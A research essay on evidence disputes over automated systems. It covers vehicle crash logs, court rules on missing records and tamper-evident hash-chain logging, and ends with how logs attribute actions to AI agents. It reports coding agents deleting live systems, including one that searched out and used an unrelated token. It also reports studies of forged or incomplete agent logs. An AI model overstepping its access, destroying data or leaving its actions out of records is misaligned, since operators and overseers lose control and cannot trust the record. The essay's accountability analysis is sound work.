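Because all scores are equally likely, the threshold is also the share of logs that developers hide. When half of developers have a log, they hide 41% of the logs. When 99% have one, they hide only 9%, but a silent developer is then very likely to be hiding a log. This hurts the few developers whose recorders really failed. At q = 0.9, the court gives them a score of 0.24, although their true scores would average 0.5.

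A mandatory recorder makes it harder for the holder to claim that there is no record. If a rule requiring a DSSAD raised q from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of hidden logs would fall from 24% to 9%. But the holder can still make that claim wherever a recorder can plausibly fail, for example in a fire or in an impact too weak to trigger it. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that a recording exists. In the Key Largo case, Tesla said the car had never sent the snapshot, which was believable until the acknowledgement on the car's computer disproved it. A rule that gave the car's owner or a regulator a receipt for every upload would have ended that dispute in 2019.

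The model can't show whether Tesla hid the snapshot. Smith told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" it because it was so helpful to the defence. If Tesla thought so at the time, the model predicts that it would have produced the snapshot, so its failure to do so looks like a mistake. If Tesla thought the snapshot was damaging, the model predicts that it would have stayed silent.

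Real people also reason less carefully than the court in the model. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game in which some participants could reveal or hide a number and others guessed the hidden numbers. The guessers were not suspicious enough, and participants with low numbers hid them more often than the theory predicts. If jurors make the same mistake, hiding a bad log benefits the holder more often than the table suggests.

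### Why a company might choose not to record

A developer that expects to hand over its records may decide not to create them. An injured person usually has the burden of proving that a defect was more likely than not, so a lack of records can defeat the claim. Suppose a claim succeeds only if the court puts the probability of a defect above 0.5. If the developer openly keeps no logs, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the claim fails, but if it keeps logs and has to disclose all of them, the claim succeeds half the time.

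This works only if the decision is open. If a company secretly stops recording, the court gives it the same low score as every other silent company, and it loses the chance to produce a good log. A company that doesn't want records is therefore better off with a written policy it can show to a court, such as automatic deletion after seven days. The freight company in the yard example might adopt one for its cab video before any accident.

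Records also show what a company knew. In the three months McGee owned his Tesla, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash. This is strong evidence that McGee was a careless driver, but the plaintiffs also used it against Tesla, which had recorded the misuse without significantly restricting his access. If Tesla had not recorded the strikeouts, it would have been harder to argue that the company should have stopped him.

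Other incentives favour recording. Developers need data to find faults, and logs often support the defence that the driver was to blame. Tesla won with that defence for years before the Key Largo verdict. But a developer may record the operator in much more detail than its own system's decisions, which would help it win cases without making the evidence fairer.

### What the operator has to gain

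Operators also have reasons to be selective. Moments after the crash, McGee said on an emergency call, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later testified that he thought Autopilot, the emergency brakes and the collision warning had all malfunctioned. He may have honestly changed his account after learning more about the car, but by then he also had a reason to share the blame. The recording of the call is valuable because he spoke before he had time to consider his legal position.

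Operators are most tempted to blame the automation when they don't expect anyone to check. In the Katy crash, the driver blamed the car's software, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). His account would have been hard to disprove without the accelerator pedal evidence.

The disclosure model applies to records that the operator controls, such as a dashcam. Few people know whether a particular driver had one running, so q is low and a driver can hide bad footage without attracting much suspicion. Phone use is harder to hide, because other companies hold copies of the evidence, as Hulu did in the Tempe case.

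The operator's main disadvantage is that the developer usually holds the machine's log. The logs that would best defend an operator tend to look worst for the developer, and the model predicts that developers will hide them. The operator also may not know what to ask for. The plaintiffs at Key Largo had lawyers, forensic experts and a specialist hacker, which an employee facing dismissal would rarely have.

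The law also limits what a court can infer from an operator's silence. In a US criminal trial, prosecutors can't ask the jury to treat a defendant's decision not to testify as a sign of guilt, although civil jurors may often draw that conclusion. The protection generally covers what a person says, not the contents of existing video or logs.

### What US courts can do about a missing record

Federal Rule 37(e), on lost electronic records, did not apply in the Key Largo case because the plaintiffs' experts had recovered the snapshot. Judge Bloom turned instead to the part of Rule 37 on disobeying discovery orders. Its harshest penalties also require wilfulness or bad faith, as well as harm to the other side and a finding that a lesser penalty would not be enough.

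By recovering the data, the plaintiffs exposed Tesla's failure but also removed most of the harm that could have justified a severe penalty. If they had not recovered it, they could have tried to use Rule 37(e), but they would have had little evidence that Tesla ever had the snapshot. They would also have had to prove that Tesla intended to deprive them of the data before a judge could tell the jury to assume it was unfavorable to Tesla.

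The committee that drafted the current rule required intent because information lost through negligence may have helped either side, including the party that lost it. Telling a jury to assume that the information was unfavorable to that party could therefore give the other side an advantage that the actual record would not have given it.

That is fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but it also helps a dishonest one that can pass off concealment as carelessness. Suppose the jury must treat every missing log as average, with a score of 0.5. A dishonest developer will hide every log that scores below 0.5. At q = 0.9, it hides half of its logs, up from 24% when the jury could draw its own conclusions.

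An order to pay costs does little to change this. A developer whose log scores 0.2 gets 0.5 if it hides the log successfully. If the other side finds the log, the developer gets the 0.2 it would have had anyway, minus some legal fees. Hiding the log is worth the risk unless the fees are very large or discovery is almost certain. Judge Bloom found no plan to hide evidence at Key Largo, but the same penalty would have done little to deter one.

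The jury's reaction may be a stronger deterrent. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs used the missing data to inflame the jury, and a company considering whether to hide a log would have to weigh that risk. But angry jurors may also punish a company that lost a file by accident, which Rule 37(e) tries to prevent.

### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars sold before then remain under the old rules from 1985. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states had to prepare national laws to implement the directive by the same date.

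An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. According to the directive's preamble, the defendant can also have to compile new documents from existing data, which might cover something like Tesla's augmented video. The court can also require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which is useful when a company delivers thousands of pages in an unusable format.

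If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended to hide anything, so a negligent search could be enough to trigger the presumption. The defendant can rebut it. The claimant must still prove the injury and its link to the defect, though the court may presume that link in some cases.

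Under the directive, a court must also presume a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble applies this to products that lack the logging equipment required by law. A developer that leaves out a required recorder is therefore treated much like one that refuses to hand over the log. The presumption helps less in driver-assistance cases, because the recording rules for those systems require so little.

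A company can still say it has no record. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a court faced with Tesla's 2024 explanation that the car never sent the snapshot would first have to decide whether the snapshot existed. A judge who accepted the explanation might have no reason to presume a defect.

The directive also changes what a developer gains by blaming the operator. When a defect and a third party's actions both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer can't use the third party's share to reduce what it owes the victim. If a similar crash happened in Europe and the court found a defect, the carmaker would owe the victims their full losses rather than 33%, and would have to try to recover part of the money from the driver. However, a court can reduce or refuse an injured driver's compensation if the driver's fault contributed to the injury.

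Defendants can ask for evidence as well. A carmaker that makes a plausible case for needing an injured driver's dashcam footage can get a court order for it. But the directive has no rule on what a court should presume if the driver fails to produce the footage, so that depends on national law.

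## Whether an outsider can tell that a record was altered

A company that hands over a log may have changed it first, and reading the log closely is a poor way to find out. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with 115 logs from AI agents. They copied each log and made one change to the copy, such as deleting a step, inserting a step that never happened or turning a failed test into a passed one. The changes were so subtle that a strong AI model shown both versions side by side could not pick out the altered copies more often than chance. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and mistakenly flagged 10% of the originals. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals.

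A tamper-evident record helps an outsider tell whether it was altered, because a later change leaves a mathematical mismatch. The record can still be altered, and the outsider can detect the mismatch only if someone other than the record's holder has kept part of the evidence.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one line of text or a day of video. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has kept only those 32 bytes can therefore check years later whether a file has changed.

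In a hash chain, the recorder calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with entry i. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy function on the log of the tractor in the freight yard. The function adds the previous hash to the entry's time in tenths of a second, squares the result and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. A real recorder would hash the whole text of the entry, not only the time. The first entry uses 100 as its previous hash. The tractor hits the visitor at 10.0 seconds.

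| Entry | Time in seconds | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator switches automation on | 1.0 | 136 | 136 |
| 2. Sensors detect a person | 6.0, later changed to 7.9 | 530 | 363 |
| 3. Warning sounds in the cab | 8.0 | 219 | 837 |
| 4. Operator presses the brake | 9.7 | 156 | 978 |

For entry 2, the recorder calculates (136 + 60)² = 38,416, which leaves a remainder of 530.

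If someone at the manufacturer later changes the detection time from 6.0 to 7.9 seconds, the tractor appears to have had about two seconds to react instead of four, and to have warned the operator almost at once. But entry 2 now gives (136 + 79)² = 46,225, which leaves a remainder of 363. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the hashes for entries 2, 3 and 4 no longer match the stored ones.

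### Why someone else needs a copy of the latest hash

The manufacturer can hide the edit by replacing the last three stored hashes with 363, 837 and 978. The formula is public and involves no secret, so the forged log is internally consistent. A stronger hash function would not prevent this, so replacing the simple checksum in Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for robots with a cryptographic hash would not, by itself, stop a manufacturer from rewriting a robot's log.

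The solution is to give an outsider the latest hash before anyone has a reason to change the log. If the police received 156 on the day of the accident, a log that ends in 978 can't be the original. To avoid detection, the manufacturer would have to find a false set of entries that also ends in 156. That is easy with the toy function, which has only 997 possible results, but not with SHA-256, which has about 10^77.

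The outside copy protects only the entries made before it. If the tractor sends out a hash once a minute, the manufacturer could still rewrite anything recorded since the last one, so the recorder should also send a hash as soon as it detects a collision. Nobody can read the log from its hash, so a manufacturer can't easily object that sending one would expose trade secrets.

### Keys that change with every entry

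Some machines are offline too often to send out hashes regularly. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper, designed a log for a machine that only occasionally contacts a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank. It works as follows:

1. The machine and the trusted computer share a secret key.
2. For each new entry, the machine uses the key to calculate a code that authenticates the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can calculate the code without the key.
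3. The machine hashes the key to produce the next one, then erases the old key.
4. When the trusted computer receives the log, it derives every key from the first one and checks the codes.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't work out any earlier key and can't forge replacements for the first 500 entries. The intruder can still write anything from entry 501 onwards.

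This works well against someone who gains access late, such as a freight company employee who breaks into the tractor's recorder after the accident. It is much weaker against the manufacturer, which set up the recorder. If the manufacturer kept the first key, it can derive all the others and rewrite the whole log. In a dispute with a developer, someone else would need to have held the first key from the start.

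*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) identifies two weaknesses in the scheme. First, an intruder can delete the most recent entries, and the shortened log will still pass verification if the trusted computer doesn't know how long it should be. Second, if an inspector examines a log on the machine and sends only the last hash and code to the trusted computer, an intruder who has the current key can change older entries, rebuild the chain and produce a valid final code. The trusted computer can detect this forgery only when it receives the whole log and checks every code. Ma and Tsudik's solution is to merge the codes for all entries into one running code, so that an intruder can't remove an entry's contribution.

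### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

A chain is also slow to check, because an outsider who has the latest hash needs data on every later entry to confirm that one entry belongs to the log. Crosby and Wallach solved this in 2009, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by arranging the hashes in a tree. The logger hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, covers the whole log.

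To prove that entry 2 belongs to the tractor's four-entry log, the manufacturer supplies the entry, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The outsider hashes entry 2, combines it with the other two hashes in order, and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the two supplied here, so a log of about a million entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, whose proofs contain more than these hashes, needed about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events, while they estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes.

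The manufacturer can also use the tree to prove that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the police received the root when the log had three entries, and it now has seven. The manufacturer sends them five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 combined, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 combined, and one for entry 7. The police can rebuild the old root from the hashes that cover entries 1 to 3, and the new root from all five. If both match, the police know that the first three entries are unchanged without having to read them.

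With proofs this short, a developer could disclose a few entries from a huge log and show that they are genuine, but it could choose only the entries that help its case. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to limit this. Whoever creates an entry can attach a label to it, such as "warning", and the tree carries the labels up to the root. The holder can then prove that a list of all entries with that label is complete. In the yard case, the operator could get every warning from the shift, including any false alarms, and check that the manufacturer had not left any out.

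These methods work only if somebody checks the roots. If the logger knows that nobody will examine a root, it can change the entries under it without being detected. It can also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the operator. Each log will pass every test until the regulator and the operator compare roots.

### Recent systems for AI agents

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything AI agents do on their own computers. Zhang's program, PunkGo, keeps such a record in a tree-structured log. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission, adds an entry and returns a receipt. PunkGo can also hold an action until a person approves it, and the log then includes both the request and the response.

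PunkGo typically took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds to record an action and could handle about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries in the log, a proof consisted of 14 hashes (448 bytes) and took 19 milliseconds to produce. Zhang also tried a log of 100,000 entries, but the program was too slow because it reloads old hashes every time it adds an entry. To test tampering, Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the proof failed, as it should.

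PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from the computer's owner. An owner with full control of the machine can stop the program, edit the database and build a new tree, and PunkGo does not yet send roots to an outsider. The log is therefore weak evidence for an operator, who could have forged it. The log also leaves out actions that PunkGo refuses. In Zhang's test, five forbidden actions left no entries, so an operator could not use the log to show that an agent had repeatedly tried to break its limits.

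*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system designed for disputes between organisations. Each entry records the action the agent proposed, the command that ran and its effects. It also names the person who approved the action and includes the prompt they saw, which partly addresses the problem with a bare "approve" click. After every 100 events, the recorder puts a root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

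On mostly artificial workloads, the recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They also edited or deleted entries at ten points in a 10,000-entry log. The hash chain alone detected the changes at nine of the ten points, missing only those to the final entry, which has no later hash to check it against. Adding the tree made those changes detectable too. A second, conflicting version of the log could be detected only with the public copy.

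*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the log to a separate machine that approves or blocks each of the agent's actions. The agent has no credentials to access this machine. The check adds at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. The system can erase personal data without breaking the hash chain by clearing an entry's encrypted contents but leaving the entry in place. A privileged insider could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless an outsider has the latest hash.

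Making a log tamper-evident takes extra computation, but not enough to be a serious obstacle. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that adding a hash chain made recording 93 times slower than simply adding entries to a list, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second. Small devices can also do this work. The system in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) processed more than 130,000 entries a second and needed less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

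Even so, the technique is rarely used. Dai and colleagues reviewed 16 widely available frameworks for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### How a log can pass every check and still mislead

Kelsey later acknowledged the most basic limit of such logs, which is that they "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (message quoted in Travis H., *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006). Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to an agent's software and then making the software write false logs. In 14 runs the software left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

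An entry can be false without anyone intending it. The tractor's software might write "warning sounded" when it sends a signal to the speaker in the cab. If the speaker's cable has come loose, the entry is wrong from the start, and the chain protects it just as it would a true one. A digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check, has the same limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that signing a record commits the signer to its accuracy but does not prove that the action happened.

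A hash also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log lists three emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail server shows four from the same account.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no amount of hashing or signing could fix this. An agent that sends only three emails, all with permission, can produce the same log as one that also sends a fourth without permission and doesn't record it. Anyone who has only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and that conclusion will be wrong in one of them.

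Such gaps already occur by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a popular program for coding agents. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked actions that the model had requested. When the model asked for several actions at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Kodathala also found that when an agent still had its own built-in tools, it used those and never contacted the machine that was supposed to approve and record its actions.

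A second record from a different source can expose these omissions. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the agent's software and the model. Comparing it with the agent's log revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In the yard, a cab camera with a microphone could similarly show whether the warning was audible.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, assume that "the record is produced by the suspects". They propose recorders outside the agents' control that number every entry, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. Before the system starts work, its deployer would publish a signed list of what will be recorded. A court could then distinguish evidence that the deployer never promised to collect from evidence that has disappeared. That would weaken the most useful excuse in Dye's disclosure model, that the record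 never existed. The design is still a proposal, without test results.

A log can also look complete when its last entries are missing. If the manufacturer deletes entries 3 and 4 from the tractor's log, the remaining hashes, 136 and 530, still match, but the log no longer shows that the warning came two seconds after the detection. An outsider with a copy of the final hash, 156, could detect the deletion, but an outsider with only a copy sent after entry 2 could not.

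The clock may also be wrong. A hash chain fixes the order of entries within one log, but it can't show that the times are correct. An outsider who notes when each hash arrives can show that the entries it covers existed by then. But hashes that arrive once a minute are too far apart to help in a dispute over a second and a half.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest an extension that could help more, in which machines record one another's latest hashes. If the tractor and the cab camera did this ten times a second, investigators could tell, to within roughly a tenth of a second, whether the operator looked at the tablet before or after the warning, even if both clocks were wrong.

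Signatures and codes made with a secret key prove little if the accused party has the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with an agent's log, using five methods that included editing, deleting and reordering entries. The system detected all 500, but the simulated attacker did not have the key. A developer with the key could rewrite the log and calculate a valid code for every entry.

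### Who could hold the outside copy

An outside witness needs little storage. In the earlier example of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, one 32-byte hash per car per minute of driving would take up about 1.9 gigabytes a day for the whole fleet. Finding a witness that both sides trust is harder.

| Witness | Reason to trust it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can require every company to take part, and gains nothing from a damages award | May have approved the system now under suspicion |
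| Insurer | Loses money if it pays a claim based on a false log | Usually insures one of the parties |
| Union | Has a reason to check the developer's claims | Wants to clear its members, and private motorists don't have one |
| Public log | Anyone can check it, and copies can outlast the company | Somebody still has to look |

A witness who has only a hash can't read or rewrite the log, so the witness's bias is less of a concern. The main risks are that the witness loses the hash or lies about it. If the recorder signs each hash, the witness can't invent a different one. The simplest arrangement for a workplace may be to send the same signed hash to both the employer's insurer and the operators' union. A developer that wanted to change the log unnoticed would then need help from two organisations that usually want opposite outcomes.

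Crosby and Wallach suggest that accounting firms could audit their clients' logs, or that a logger could publish its latest hash in a newspaper. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on an intermediary in advance. When they have, a cheaper service can replace it, such as a timestamping authority, which signs each hash along with the time it arrived. An employer and its operators can agree on an intermediary before any accident, but a pedestrian can't, which is a good reason to make at least one copy of the hash public.

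Regulators do not yet require any of this for AI systems in general. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. It doesn't require hashes or an outside witness either.

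### Which accusations the technique can settle

The technique is most useful when one side accuses the other of changing a record after the event.

| Accusation | What an earlier outside copy of the hash can show |
|---|---|
| The developer edited the log after the crash | Whether the log changed after the outsider received the hash |
| The operator edited the dashcam footage | The same, if the camera also sent out a hash |
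| The developer destroyed the log | That a log existed, but not what was in it |
| The software wrote a false entry | Nothing without a second record |
| The log leaves out an important event | Nothing without a second record |
| The operator noticed the warning and ignored it | Only that the log entry about the warning is unchanged |

A hash sent to a regulator can also clear an honest developer. Xiaomi published its timeline of the Tongling crash three days after the event. If the car had sent a hash of its data to a regulator on the night of the crash, Xiaomi could have proved that nobody had edited the data between then and publication. The hash would not have shown whether the company's summary of that data was fair.

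Genuine entries are also better at disproving a sweeping claim than at proving one. If a developer says that its tractors always warn the operator at least two seconds before an impact, one genuine entry showing a warning half a second before refutes it. To prove the claim, the developer would need evidence that its logs cover every impact, which the hashes can't supply.

The disputes over the crashes at Tempe, Tongling and Key Largo were mostly about missing data, or about what a person could reasonably have done in the time available, rather than about editing. If the tractor's log is genuine, the manufacturer can't pretend that the sensors detected the visitor later than they did, but a court would still have to decide whether the operator should have been looking up.

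## Whether an agent's log shows who acted

In December 2025, an Amazon tool that businesses use to track their cloud spending stopped working in part of mainland China. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had allowed its AI coding agent, Kiro, to change the system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon blamed "user error", not AI, and said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a cloud system gives to a person or program).

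In a car, sensors on the wheel and pedals usually show whether the person or the machine acted. A software agent and its operator may work through the same account, so the log may not show which of them gave a command.

The number of incidents was also in dispute. The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

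### How both accounts can be true

Suppose someone gives an engineer's role more access than it needs. The engineer asks Kiro to fix a fault and lets it work without checking each step. Kiro has the engineer's permissions, so when it plans to rebuild the system from scratch, nothing stops it from deleting the live version first.

This sequence is invented, but it fits what both sides said. The deletion would have failed if the role had been narrower, and nobody would have attempted it without Kiro's plan. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call the broad role or the plan the cause.

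Amazon argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool or manual action". An engineer can also be given too much access, but still has to decide to delete a live system. It is unclear whether an agent is more likely to do so. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish data that outsiders could check.

The phrase "user error" may also refer to two people. The engineer who ran Kiro had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Someone else may have set those permissions. In that case, the engineer either made the mistake of trusting the agent or made no mistake.

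Six records would help to separate the accounts.

| Record | Evidence against a person | Evidence against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Engineer asked for a rebuild | Engineer asked for a small repair |
| Permissions granted | Role had more access than the task needed | Role had the usual access, and Kiro misused it |
| Who widened the access | Engineer or a colleague did so by hand | Kiro found or obtained the access itself |
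| Agent's plan | Plan listed the deletion, and the engineer could read it | Plan left out the deletion or changed later |
| Command | Engineer wrote or edited it | Kiro wrote and ran it |
| Approval shown | Engineer accepted a clear warning or had turned warnings off | Kiro described the deletion as a routine fix |

Some of the evidence against the agent is also evidence against Amazon, which designed it. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, so a record of Kiro's settings would also be relevant evidence. The Financial Times reported that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

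After the December outage, AWS began requiring a second reviewer for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, this doesn't fit well with the claim that the outage was simple user error. The requirement is weak evidence either way, because a second reviewer could catch a person's mistake or an agent's. US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later safety improvements to prove fault, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

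Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore have to choose between the account of anonymous employees and that of Amazon, which sells Kiro.

### When the agent uses its operator's account

AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, the Financial Times reported. This is convenient, because the agent can do whatever the engineer can do without anyone setting up a new account. But an ordinary log may then contain only an entry like this invented one:

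`14:07:31 | user: engineer-17 | action: delete environment | target: billing-live | result: success`

The log entry is the same whether the engineer typed the command, the agent proposed it and waited while the engineer read the details, or the agent ran it while the engineer was at lunch.

A company can blame an engineer for an agent's action by pointing to the engineer's name in the log, and an engineer who deleted a system by hand can claim that the agent did it. Some logs also name the program that sent a command, which helps, but a person can use that program too. A burst of commands faster than anyone could type suggests an agent or a script but doesn't show who started it.

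In a second case, in April 2026, an agent used a credential that may never have been meant for it. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, wrote that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, through a single request to Railway, its cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Accounts differ on how the agent got that power. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS let the agent work with access to live systems. In a more detailed account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed. It then searched for another token (a string of characters that works like a password) and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete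 databases.

The case against PocketOS is stronger if it gave the agent the access, but more of the responsibility falls on the companies behind Cursor and Claude if the agent went looking for it. Railway also contributed by issuing a token with such wide powers and deleting the backups along with the database. Crane blamed the agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway's log could not show how the agent got the access, because a request with a valid token looks the same however the sender obtained it. That evidence would have to come from a log of the files the agent opened.

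The same question arose in October 2026 over a Swedish reality competition. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of the whole season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* added that the agent had access to the production server. Both headlines focus on the agent, but a person presumably gave it that access and left it unsupervised.

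### What a log entry needs to contain

The simplest improvement is to give the agent its own identity. The *Singapore Consensus* report (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal for this from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services. An agent would prove which agent it is, whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do, instead of acting as if it were the user.

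The invented entry below records the same deletion as before, with enough detail to investigate it.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Coding agent, version 3.2, session 8841 | Who sent the command? |
| Acting for | Engineer 17 | Whose task was it? |
| Delegated authority | May edit and restart `billing-test` until 17:00; team lead granted this at 09:00 | What had someone allowed? |
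| Instruction | "Fix the failed cost report" | What did the engineer ask for? |
| Tool call and parameters | Delete environment; target `billing-live`; keep backups: no | What exactly did the agent do? |
| Approval | Screen showed "Apply fix?" with the details hidden; engineer accepted after 1.8 seconds | What did the engineer agree to? |
| Result | Success at 14:07:31; 41 tables deleted | What happened? |

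The engineer asked for a repair and approved an action that did not look like a deletion. The agent had permission to change only the test system, yet the command succeeded on the live one, so the access controls also failed. The original entry pointed only to the engineer, but an investigator could now question the agent's plan, the design of the approval screen and the person who configured the controls.

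The log also needs to include what the agent read, because attackers can hide instructions in web pages or documents, and an agent may follow them as if they came from its operator. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers also record the plans an agent rejected and how outside information influenced its decisions. A log this detailed may contain customer data and passwords, so it needs protection.

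Agents that delegate work make attribution harder. If the engineer's agent had started a second agent to handle the repair, the second agent's name would appear beside the deletion. The log would need to link the two and show what authority the first had passed on. Some helper agents exist for only a few seconds, so giving each a permanent account is impractical. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that accounts and credentials for machines already outnumber those for people by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations. It describes software that grants access only when a task needs it and withdraws it afterwards. This would leave a record of each grant and limit the damage an agent could do.

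An agent can also contribute to a failure without sending any commands. In March 2026, Amazon disputed reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It again described this as user error. A complete log would show that the engineer issued every command. To judge whether following the advice was reasonable, an investigator would need the advice, the wiki page and any warning that the page was old.

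Fortune (2026) reported that an internal company document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting where staff were to discuss them. Whoever deleted it may have been correcting an error or trying to protect the tools' reputation. An investigator would want the earlier draft and the reason for the change.

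### How close current systems come

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a log must contain before anyone can use it to assign responsibility. They name five dimensions:

- **Action recoverability:** whether the record includes each important action in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** whether it also includes the surrounding steps, such as retries, approvals and transfers between agents.
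- **Policy checkability:** whether someone can tell from the record if the agent broke a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** whether the record connects the action to everyone and everything behind it.
- **Evidence integrity:** whether an outsider can trust that nobody changed the record, which they grade on a scale from no protection, through hash chains, to digital signatures.

One missing field can provably make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Suppose a company requires a second person to approve every deletion. If its log has no field for that approval, the entries won't show whether anyone followed the rule.

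Nian and colleagues draw on three sources of evidence. The first is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. This is plausible, but the scan did not assess the logs, and a program with serious security flaws can still record its actions well.

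A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It saves the call's arguments and output, the time and the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

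Speed is therefore a poor reason for not keeping such a record. But even Aegis only partly solves attribution, because it records which program made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it. If an agent works under an engineer's account, a faster or more detailed log of the account's activity won't show that chain.

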